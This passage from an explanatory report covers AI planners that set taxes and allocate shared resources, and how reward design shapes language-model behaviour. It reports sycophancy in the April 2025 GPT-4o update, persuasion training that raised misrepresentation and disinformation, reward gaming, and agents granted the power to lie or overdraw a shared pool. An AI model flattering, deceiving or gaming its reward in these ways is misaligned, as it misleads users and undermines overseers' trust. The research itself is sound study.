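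The ten selfish drivers all took road A until the difference reward changed their objectives and spread them over both roads. A planner could get the same result without changing their objectives by charging a toll on road A that each driver values at 4.5 minutes. With five drivers on A, travel time plus the toll comes to 9.5 minutes for each, which is less than the 10 minutes on B. A sixth driver would raise the total to 10.5, so five drivers take each road, which is the best split.

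A planner suits systems whose participants are people, or agents from competing developers, because the designer doesn't need control over how they learn. The designer must still have the power to charge the toll and must find the right one, which a planner can search for by trial and error. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this field, describes a planner that learned to pay or fine players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It began by rewarding cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once so many players cooperated that the rewards became expensive.

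### Two levels of learning

For any set of rules τ (tau), the participants eventually settle on some behaviour a*(τ), in which each does the best it can for itself. The planner looks for the rules that maximise

W(τ, a*(τ)),

where W is the welfare function. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and the followers respond.

The planner doesn't know a*(τ) in advance, and participants need time to find it. If the planner introduces the toll and measures travel times before any driver has switched roads, the total is still 100 minutes and the toll looks useless. Every change of rules also changes what participants should learn. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that when both sides learn at similar speeds, the rules always suit the participants' past behaviour. The usual remedy is to train in nested loops, where participants adapt quickly to fixed rules in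 the inner loop and the planner changes the rules slowly in the outer one.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how long a planner needs to keep tax rates fixed before changing them. In the simulation, the planner is a language model that sets income tax rates for up to 100 workers, also played by language models, who choose how many hours to work. The planner reached 62 per cent of the best achievable welfare with a tax year of 8 steps, 85 per cent with 64 steps, and 90 per cent with 128 or 256. Runs with shorter years were also shorter overall, but the planner had a similar number of tries, about 30 to 50 tax schedules, in every run with years of up to 128 steps.

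### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) popularized training a planner and its taxpayers together. Its simulated workers gather and trade wood and stone, and build houses for coins. Some workers earn more per house than others. Each worker's reward rises with its after-tax money, with diminishing returns, and falls with its effort. The planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue is shared equally among all workers.

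In one version, the planner's score was

equality × productivity,

where productivity is total income and equality is 1 − N/(N − 1) × the Gini coefficient for N workers. Unlike the measure used in the orchard, this one falls all the way to 0 when one worker has everything. In another version, the planner maximised a weighted sum of the workers' utilities, with more weight on the poor.

Training both levels from scratch could easily fail. A worker that has not yet learned to earn much can lose by working under high taxes, and may learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the penalty for effort and then the taxes, starting with random tax rates so that workers learned to handle many tax schedules. The planner began to optimise only after about 30 million steps. When it started too early, the workers' poor decisions distorted its score and it failed to improve.

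The planner's baselines were no taxes, a version of the US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula gives the best rates for a simple economy in which everybody makes one decision, and in such an economy the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the building economy with four workers, the planner raised equality × productivity by 12 per cent over the Saez tax and the weighted sum by 8 per cent. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6 and 2 per cent. Having no taxes always gave the highest productivity and the lowest equality.

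The Saez formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, the best builder bought less wood and stone when taxed at a higher rate. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of the least skilled workers, who were far below the bracket that had changed.

High earners in the simulation also learned to game the taxes by shifting their work between years. With four workers, the planner set its highest rates on middle incomes. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on income between 39 and 160 coins and 10 per cent on the rest. A worker who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays about 119 in tax. A worker who earns 261 in one year and 39 in the other has the same total income but pays about 78. High earners didn't shift their work in this way under the US schedule, where rates rise with income and concentrating income in one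 year would increase the tax. The planner lost more revenue as this gaming increased, but it still collected more than the other systems did.

The workers could not hide income or leave the country. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the ranking of the tax systems depends on this restriction and on the choice of welfare function. Tacchetti and colleagues add that the planner's rates of up to 80 per cent on lower incomes seem unlikely to be politically acceptable. Zheng and colleagues do not consider their results ready for real policy. *TaxAgent (2025)*, a later planner based on a language model, also achieved a better social outcome than the Saez tax in simulation. But such results are weak evidence about real taxes unless the simulated workers respond as people would.

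### Four people and a field of flowers

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested a planner on real people. Four players share a pool of 200 units, shown to them as flowers in a field. Each round, the planner divides the pool among the players. Each player keeps part of their allocation as earnings and gives back the rest, which grows by 40 per cent as it returns to the pool. The pool can't exceed 200 units. The game ends if the pool runs out, and otherwise lasts 40 rounds, though the players don't know this. The planner's objective is the surplus, which is the total the four players keep over the whole game.

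To refill a pool of 200, the players have to return 200/1.4, or about 143 units. That leaves about 57 units a round for the group to keep, or nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds. If they all keep everything in the first round, they get 200 in total.

The game is a social dilemma if the planner always gives equal shares. A player who keeps all 50 units instead of 14 gains 36 at once. If the others return enough to sustain their shares, the pool falls to 150 and everyone's next allocation falls by 12.5, so the defector bears only a quarter of the loss.

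An obvious alternative is to allocate units in proportion to what each player returned in the previous round. However, a player who returns nothing then receives nothing, has nothing to return in the next round, and is out for good. Koster and colleagues combined the two rules in one formula:

allocation = w × (pool / 4) + (1 − w) × pool × (player's last return / all last returns).

At w = 1 the shares are equal, at w = 0 they are proportional, and w = 0.5 gives a mixed rule.

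### Training on virtual players

A planner needs far more games than people can play, so the researchers built substitutes for people. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, the preprint of the study, describe the procedure:

1. Groups of people played 537 games under various rules, including random allocations and many values of w.
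2. Neural networks with a memory of the game learned to predict how much a person would return, given the current allocations, everyone's previous returns and the size of the pool.
3. Four of these virtual players played simulated games, and reinforcement learning adjusted the planner to increase their total surplus.
4. New groups of people played under the finished planner, which no longer learned.

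The virtual players don't maximise anything. They imitate what people did, including their mistakes and their generosity.

In the first experiment, 160 groups played, 40 under each rule. The planner's surplus was about 150 per cent higher than under the proportional rule, which was the best fixed rule. The table shows how many games lasted all 40 rounds and how unequal the players' earnings were.

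| Rule | Lasted with at least one player | Lasted with all four | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Planner | 65% | 36% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

The equal and mixed rules have low Gini coefficients mainly because nobody earned much. The planner's figure is uncertain because of the paper's wording, which is that 55 per cent of the games that lasted still had all four players. That would be 36 per cent of all games, hardly better than the mixed rule. But 26 of the 40 games lasted, and no whole number of games is 55 per cent of 26, while 22 games are exactly 55 per cent of 40. The correct figure may therefore be 55 per cent of all games.

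The planner did not keep the pool going significantly longer than the proportional rule, so most of its advantage must have come from larger earnings while the pool lasted. One likely reason is that, in the preprint's simulations, a player left alone tended to return more than the pool needed, and any growth above 200 units is lost.

### What the planner learned

The planner punished defectors briefly, typically withholding allocations for one to five rounds before making them a generous offer. Under the proportional rule, by contrast, a player who returned nothing once was permanently excluded. The planner's offers were more closely related to what players returned next than to what they had returned before, so it seems to have used generosity to draw people back in.

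The planner also gave more equal shares when the pool was full. To check that the size of the pool was the cause, the researchers gave the planner false figures for it in simulated games. When they understated the pool by 90 per cent, the planner behaved much like the proportional rule, and when they overstated it, the shares became more equal. The planner's score did not reward equality, but among the games that lasted, those with a higher surplus were also more equal, probably because the surplus is higher when all four players stay in the game.

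Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that copies this behaviour. It uses the same formula, but w now depends on the pool:

w = (pool / 200)²².

They chose the exponent 22 because it gave the virtual players the highest surplus. With a full pool, the shares are equal. w falls to 0.32 with 190 units in the pool, 0.10 with 180, and below 0.002 with 150. A player who returned nothing last round therefore gets about 15 units from a pool of 190, but less than a tenth of a unit from a pool of 150. Players can return only whole units, so someone who receives less than one can't contribute. The rule first lets the pool recover through the players who return the most, then gives the others enough to take part again.

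### Later experiments with people

In the second experiment, groups earned more under the simple rule and the planner than under the proportional rule, with no clear difference between the first two. Earnings were more equal under the simple rule than under either the planner or the proportional rule. The researchers then trained new virtual players on all the games collected so far and used them to train a new planner. In a third experiment, with 80 groups under each, groups earned more under this planner than under the simple rule, but their players' earnings were less equal. The preprint's simulations show the same trade-off: adding a penalty for inequality to the planner's score reduced the surplus, and larger penalties reduced it further.

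Players clearly preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. However, the instructions explained how the simple rule worked, while players under the planner learned only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, so the ratings may partly reflect this difference.

People might also learn to exploit a planner once they know it better. To test this, a fourth experiment had 80 groups play three games in a row, half under the new planner and half under the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after every round. As extra help, the groups under the proportional rule were told that the field would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29 per cent of each allocation. The surplus was still larger under the planner in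 all three games. From the first game to the third, it grew under the planner and fell under the proportional rule. The experiment didn't include the simple rule, so it can't show whether players would have improved just as much under that.

Players in this game can keep only what the planner gives them, whereas the agents in GovSim take fish directly from the lake. The planner's power to exclude people works like a fishing quota that nobody can break. The same allocations would be less effective if people could ignore the quota.

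### Planners on networks

Many shared resources are made up of small, overlapping pools. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extends the problem to a simulated network of 50 individuals with an average of four neighbours each. Every individual is the centre of a local pool, shared with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to all the pools they belong to, each pool grows by half, up to a limit, and the planner divides it among its members. Individuals tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. Those with too few resources can't cooperate, even if they would gain from it.

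The fixed rules failed. Equal shares reduced cooperation to almost nothing, and proportional shares kept only about half the population cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. The planner, which was scored on the population's average resources, reached nearly full cooperation over 200 steps. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, the Gini coefficient under the planner was about 0.3.

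Without guidance, the planner failed to find this solution in all eight training runs, because early mistakes led to a collapse from which it learned little. Imitating the equal and proportional rules at first didn't help enough. When the planner also imitated a rule that shifts between the two as the pool grows, based on the one from Koster and colleagues' experiments, seven of eight runs succeeded. The planner stopped imitating halfway through training.

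The planner was also fragile. On new networks and over 20,000 steps, its results worsened on two of the four network types, and inequality rose. A simpler rule that Oin and colleagues copied from the planner held up on all four. In pools centred on individuals with few neighbours, this rule sometimes reserves more for the individual at the centre, who might otherwise become too poor to cooperate. In pools centred on individuals with a moderate number of neighbours, it mostly rewards contributions. In pools centred on hubs, it shares more equally when resources are plentiful. On the networks with hubs, the rule produced a Gini coefficient of 0.28, the same as when everyone cooperates and every pool is shared equally. The remaining inequality therefore came from the network, since some individuals belong to more pools than others.

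A version of the rule that ignored the number of neighbours worked well only where everyone had the same number. All of this evidence comes from simulations in which individuals follow one fixed rule for copying their neighbours and the networks never change.

### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

A planner's training is only as good as its model of the participants. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a paradox in which a designer needs to know how people behave under rules to find good ones, but can observe that behavior only once the rules exist. One method starts from random rules, then repeatedly collects games played by people, trains new virtual players and trains a new planner. After about seven rounds, it produced rules that people preferred to strong human designs.

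An earlier study from the same group shows that the model of people used to train a planner can affect how much people like the planner. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used a public goods game in which one player received 10 coins a round and three others received between 2 and 10 each. Contributions grew by 60 per cent, and a planner divided the proceeds. The study trained one planner on virtual players that imitated people and another on players that maximised their own earnings. Of the 736 people who tried both, 57 per cent preferred the planner trained on imitations. When the starting amounts were unequal, the planner trained on earnings-maximising players paid mainly the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. When the starting amounts were equal, the two planners were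 about equally popular.

Virtual players that imitate people have the opposite weakness, because they can't invent a trick that nobody used in the recorded games, whereas the reward-trained workers in the AI Economist discovered tax gaming by themselves. A designer could test the same planner against both kinds of player, using imitations to see how people usually respond and reward-trained agents to search for loopholes. Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that participants who know their behaviour will serve as training data may change it to get more favourable rules.

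In the shared-pool game, the virtual players predicted people's results closely, even for the simple rule, which was not in their training data. The three-game test adds some evidence that people don't quickly exploit the rules. But the human players were all online volunteers from the UK and the US, and they had about 80 rounds to look for weaknesses, while taxpayers have years, much more money at stake, and help from accountants.

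### Who understands and authorises the planner?

People have more reason to accept a rule if they can see why it treats them as it does. Zheng and colleagues could offer no intuitive explanation of their planner's tax schedules, which changed with the layout of the map. The simple rules suggest that a designer can often deploy a readable copy instead of the planner. Doing so reduced the surplus slightly at most in the shared-pool game, and made the results more robust on networks. A readable copy may not always exist, though. In the voting study, the researchers made one more likely by giving the planner no memory, so that its payments depended only on the current round and could be shown on a single chart.

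A harder problem is who decides what the planner should maximise. In the shared-pool game, the researchers chose total surplus, but the players preferred a rule that produced slightly less of it and shared it more evenly. The voting study was meant to avoid this by letting participants choose. They played under two sets of rules and voted for one, and the planner's score was the number of votes virtual players would give it.

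This planner won 66 per cent of the votes against equal sharing and 61 per cent against a rule that returned each player's own contribution with growth. The strongest alternative paid players according to the fraction of their coins they had contributed. Under that rule, if the rich player gives 5 of 10 coins and three poor players each give both of their 2 coins, the fund grows to 17.6. The poor players get about 5 each and the rich player 2.5. The planner won 54.5 per cent against this rule, but did no better than it when the starting amounts were most unequal. The planner had learned a similar rule, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It also won 62 per cent against people who had trained for about an hour to do the same job.

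A vote can identify what most people want without protecting the minority. The researchers acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities to the planner's score, much as laws do. Somebody would have to choose those protections and decide who gets a vote. The players also voted on the payments they experienced without knowing which referee was an AI, so their votes don't show that they consented to having an AI set the payments.

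Karten and colleagues let their simulated workers dismiss the planner, which gave them more control than a vote used only for training. At the end of each tax year, the workers could vote to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger, after reading both candidates' platforms. Welfare rose further under this arrangement. The voters were language models playing roles, so the result can't show whether real people would regard such a planner as legitimate.

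Koster and colleagues explicitly reject "AI government" as a conclusion from the voting study. They want AI to help develop policies and elected representatives to decide whether to adopt them. This arrangement works best with a rule like the one for the flower field, which representatives can read, debate and amend before it applies to anyone. It is much harder with a planner that adjusts everyone's allocation each round, because its decisions take effect before anybody has reviewed them.

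## Do wider objectives change how language models behave?

A planner changes the rules and leaves the participants' goals alone. If the participants are language models, a designer can also write a wider goal into the prompt, the text that a model reads before it acts. This makes three interventions easy to confuse:

- A goal in the prompt tells the model what to aim for but doesn't change the model itself.
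- A reward in training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any prompt.
- Rules in the environment, such as a catch limit or a vote, change what a model can do and what happens when it does it.

Any of these three might lead a group of models to look after a lake, so an experiment that changes one of them is weak evidence about the other two.

### Approval as a reward

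Developers train a language model first to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and finally to maximize several reward signals through reinforcement learning. Some of these signals come from human approval, either directly or through a reward model.

Approval usually has a narrow scope and a short horizon. People tend to rate an answer before acting on it. Someone who asks how to confront their boss can press thumbs-up before the meeting, and the boss never rates the advice. If the developer scores each answer separately, the score also leaves out the answer's effect on the rest of the conversation, which is equivalent to a discount factor of zero between turns.

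### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

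A weighted sum shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer wins when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w,

which is true for any w above about 0.29. The main signal can therefore keep most of the weight and still lose. These numbers are only an illustration, as OpenAI gave no weights. It also called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

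The checks before launch missed much the same problem as the reward did. Results from OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response instead.

A longer horizon would not necessarily have helped. According to the technology news site The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the sycophantic version won the A/B tests because users came back more often. Return visits happen later than a thumbs-up, but they mainly measure the platform's long-run interest, and people may well return to a chatbot that flatters them.

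OpenAI quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. It then restored the earlier version of the model. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

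Most of the specific changes that followed were to launch checks. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a launch over issues such as deception or personality even when A/B tests looked good. These changes to metrics can stop a bad model from reaching users, but they don't alter what training rewards.

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had also changed how it used feedback and was getting better at measuring long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for, but it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. The sycophantic version had reportedly done well on that kind of measure. In January 2026, OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT and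 said that ads would not influence answers, which were "optimized based on what’s most helpful to you" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI did not explain in these posts how it measures long-term benefit or how much this counts in training.

### Feedback after the outcome

One way to lengthen the horizon is to ask for approval later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. Each shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products whose features only the chatbot can see. Training then works as follows:

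1. A simulated shopper questions the chatbot and buys one product or nothing.
2. The simulation reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
3. The shopper compares two such conversations and picks the better service.
4. The chatbot trains on these choices.

Ordinary training on human feedback leaves out the second step, so a chatbot can improve its rating either by helping the shopper choose well or by making a bad choice sound good. Revealing the outcome removes most of the benefit of overselling a bad choice, because the chatbot's claims don't change the product's features. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulator would help, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

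The real result was scored separately from the ratings. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8. Ratings rose during training with both immediate feedback and feedback after the outcome, but this score fell below zero with immediate feedback and rose only when feedback came after the outcome.

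The simulated shopper was Llama-3.1-70B, and the chatbots were much smaller Llama models. Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, with half using each.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
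| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why approval is a poor guide. Anyone comparing the two chatbots on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference, or slightly preferred the one that misled people.

The training also affected performance on other tasks, although both chatbots had trained only on shopping. On a set of tests for hallucination (making things up), the original model averaged 0.44 accuracy. Accuracy rose to 0.50 after training with outcomes and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

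These results support only a modest change of reward. The researchers gave participants their requirements, and participants chose from a few set questions and learned the outcome straight away. Real advice about health or careers can take years to prove right or wrong, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulated outcome may not capture such cases. The reward also still counts only the user's satisfaction, so a chatbot that sells someone a loudspeaker they love gets full reward even if the loudspeaker keeps the neighbours awake.

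### Rewards that look several turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, lengthened the horizon within a conversation. Their method generates several possible continuations after each reply, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, and scores the conversations that result:

reward for a reply = average of (task success − length penalty + interactivity).

Interactivity is another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is. A clarifying question may receive no immediate reward but lead to a better result two turns later. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately but guesses several details wrong, while another asks about those details first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the first reply, but a reward that accounted for the next two or three turns strongly favored the second.

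Wu and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour from a prompt that encouraged the model to ask questions. The table compares the original Llama-3.1-8B, the same model with this prompt, and the version trained on the longer-run reward throughout.

| Measure | Original | With prompt | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the intended document (BLEU, 0 to 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
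| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when editing documents (0 to 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The prompt helped, but training helped more. The largest gain was in interactivity, though this is less impressive because the reward included a rating of interactivity. On document editing, a version that kept everything else the same but scored each reply immediately did worse than versions that looked one to three turns ahead. This comparison is a better test of the longer horizon.

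In a study with 201 people writing documents, users of the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time than users of the original. On a separate set of questions, the coding version asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent for the original. But it answered only 72 per cent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 per cent.

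### Training to win an audience

Rewarding models for winning people over might make them less helpful, even if rewards for later outcomes can make them more helpful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes or attract attention on social media. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini picked the one they preferred. The model then trained on the majority's choice. In the version shown here, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

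The win rate below is against the model's untrained version, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
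| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Dishonesty rose in five of the six cases. Models invented a silicone case in one sales pitch and raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80 in one post. They had been prompted to be truthful, so a good goal in the prompt didn't fully offset a bad reward in training.

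Most of the changes were small in absolute terms. About 4 more of Qwen's sales pitches per 1,000 were misleading after training, while its win rate hardly changed. Llama's disinformation on social media fell. The abstract overstates the link between success and harm, because for sales and elections it pairs success rates and harm rates from different training runs. The main comparison is also with untrained models rather than models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change could come from the extra training itself. But the gain in persuasiveness extended beyond the simulated audience. When El and Zou showed real people product descriptions by Llama, 56 per cent of the choices went to the trained version.

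### Goals and hints in the prompt

Most experiments on groups of models do not change the models' weights. In the original GovSim study, Piatti and colleagues put five copies of a model in charge of a shared lake, pasture or river. The instructions explained how the resource worked and avoided encouraging cooperation or greed. Each model had 15 runs. GPT-4o kept the resource going for the full twelve months in 53 per cent of them, Claude 3 Opus in 47 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent. Most of the other models never did, and many used up the resource in the first month.

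These results date from 2024 and partly reflect whether the models could do the arithmetic. When a model had to choose a catch by itself, it chose a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time. Models that were better at this sustained the resource for longer in the full game.

Piatti and colleagues then added one sentence to each agent's memory about how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. Groups lasted four months longer on average. The researchers call this universalisation, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gives the agents the sustainable limit, which a selfish agent could use to make sure it still has fish next year. The result is therefore better evidence that the information helped than that the agents adopted a wider goal.

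Another test added a newcomer with a narrower goal to a group of four established GPT-4o agents. It was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full length fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average catch per agent fell by almost half. In one run, the others talked the newcomer into taking less. The newcomer also hadn't seen the group's earlier months, so its goal may not explain the whole difference.

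Newer models can still fail when their instructions cover only their own interests. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Four copies of one model drew electricity from a shared reserve whose refill rate depended on how full it was. Each agent had to keep its own service running and couldn't communicate with the others.

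All three models preserved the reserve when its fastest refill rate could cover their needs. When their needs were 20 per cent higher than that rate, they overdrew the reserve. Their early requests averaged 1.21 times the fastest refill rate, which left them with less electricity later.

Agents could have avoided this without a wider scope. The researchers calculated that agents that each optimized only for their own service, with a discount factor of 0.95 per round, would sustain the reserve. The models behaved more like agents with a lower discount factor. They may have given too little weight to later rounds or failed to work out how the reserve would respond. Their prompts didn't ask them to preserve the reserve, so the comparison can't show whether such an instruction would have helped.

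Telling agents to like one another does not reliably substitute for giving them a wider goal. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added statements about agents' attitudes, trust and influence to the agents' prompts. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B on the GovSim fishery. With three agents, entirely positive relations clearly beat entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons.

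However, telling agents that they had positive relations didn't consistently work better than saying nothing about their relations. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 hardly changed, Llama improved in several set-ups, and the other two models sometimes did better and sometimes worse. When Shen and colleagues used similar prompts in debates about factual questions, describing positive relations usually made the final answers less accurate than leaving the description out. Agents that get on well may agree on a wrong answer as well as on a sustainable catch.

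A prompt can also improve coordination without mentioning anyone's welfare. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had each agent work out whether a task required the group to act together, take turns or divide something up, and then take the part that matched its own role. Since the agents reasoned alike, they tended to arrive at the same division without talking. In GovSim, the group's total gain was 400 units, compared with 207 when agents tried to predict one another's moves. Like Kant-Q, the method relied on agents acting alike, but it required no training.

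### Rules in the environment

The next two studies changed the rules. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared pool of $120. Whatever they left in the pool doubled each round, up to $120. In one version, all four were equals. In another, one agent was a boss who moved last, after seeing what the others took, and could take up to $30 like everyone else. In a third, a king also moved last but could take any amount. In the final version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

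Borah tested eleven models, including Grok-4.1, Gemini-3.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table covers six of them and shows how often the pool lasted all twelve rounds, with five runs in each version.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
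| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison between the boss and the king is the most informative, because they differ only in name and in the limit on how much they can take. For GPT-5, removing that limit cut survival from all five runs to none. The model's weights were the same, so its good behaviour among equals didn't guarantee good behaviour when it had more power.

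This game is more forgiving than GovSim, so the success among equals doesn't prove that models have become more cooperative since the first GovSim study. An agent that takes $3 scores 1 point. If it leaves the money, every agent scores 0.75 that round. An agent that holds back therefore gives up only 0.25 points at first, whereas a fish left in GovSim's lake earns nobody anything that month. The same model, GPT-4o, lasted in every run of this game but in only about half of the GovSim runs.

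Models can also write rules for themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a fishery propose laws as short computer programs. A law could limit catches, fine people, share out savings or expel a member. The software tested each proposal and showed the agents its likely effects, and the proposal became law if a majority voted for it. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round and starved if its savings couldn't cover a shortfall.

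Rehm ran each version 40 times, using eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, and two each from the Qwen 3.5 and Mistral families. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted all twelve rounds with nobody starving rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75 per cent with them. This result is promising but uncertain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.21).

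Laws hardly helped when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, the lake could eventually supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. Only one in 40 governed groups avoided starvation. The agents often proposed expelling someone, but they passed only 1.6 per cent of the laws whose preview named the agent to be expelled.

Rehm then replayed votes on one such law, varying how the law was presented to the voters. They approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the victim and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. A gap remained even when they were shown the full program.

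An initial shared fund of 100 units raised the share of groups that survived without starvation to 27.5 per cent. The fund could cover a shortfall of 7 units a round for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game, but the agents still had to pass a law to distribute it. Extended reasoning raised the share to the same level, but all 11 groups that succeeded with it removed at least one member, whereas 10 of the 11 that succeeded with the fund kept all five.

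This study also contains the clearest test of putting a wider goal in the prompt. Rehm asked models to vote on a law that would remove either themselves or another agent, and added a short note to the prompt. Notes about duty to the community made models much more willing to remove themselves, but had far less effect on their willingness to remove another agent. A note about self-interest made them more willing to remove other agents. Under severe scarcity, changing one sentence could raise approval of self-removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. A stated goal can therefore greatly change a single decision, but such a large swing also suggests that the models have no settled view on the matter.

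None of these group experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026. Several used small or cheaper versions of recent models, which matters because success in GovSim depended partly on calculation. Better calculation should help a model find a sustainable catch, but it could also help a king work out how much to take.

### Training on the group's outcome

The group experiments changed prompts and rules but did not train any model on its group's performance, so they can't show whether a wider reward would make language models share a resource better. RLHS and CollabLLM changed the reward, but both still served one user at a time.

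The closest evidence from training comes from tasks without a shared resource. Ben-Gal and Tong trained teams of language models on a common score for solving maths problems, where no model had to give anything up for the others. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single model to improve results for the group of people it served worst, so it had no other model to compete with.

A direct test would give copies of one model the same prompt and the same lake to fish, and train some to maximize their own catch and others to maximize the group's. It would then need to move the copies to a different resource with a different growth rate, because otherwise a model that had only learned to take 10 tons a month would look the same as one that had learned to consider everyone.

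## How do wider objectives fail, and when is a narrow one safer?

Even if training on the group's catch taught language models to look after a lake, a score based on the catch would leave out other things people may want from the lake, such as clean water and otters. A wider objective can still omit things or measure them badly, and an agent may learn to pursue the score instead of what the score stands for. A powerful agent with a wide, long-run goal also has reasons to gain influence that an agent with a narrower goal lacks, even if none of these other problems occur.

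### Goals that the objective leaves out

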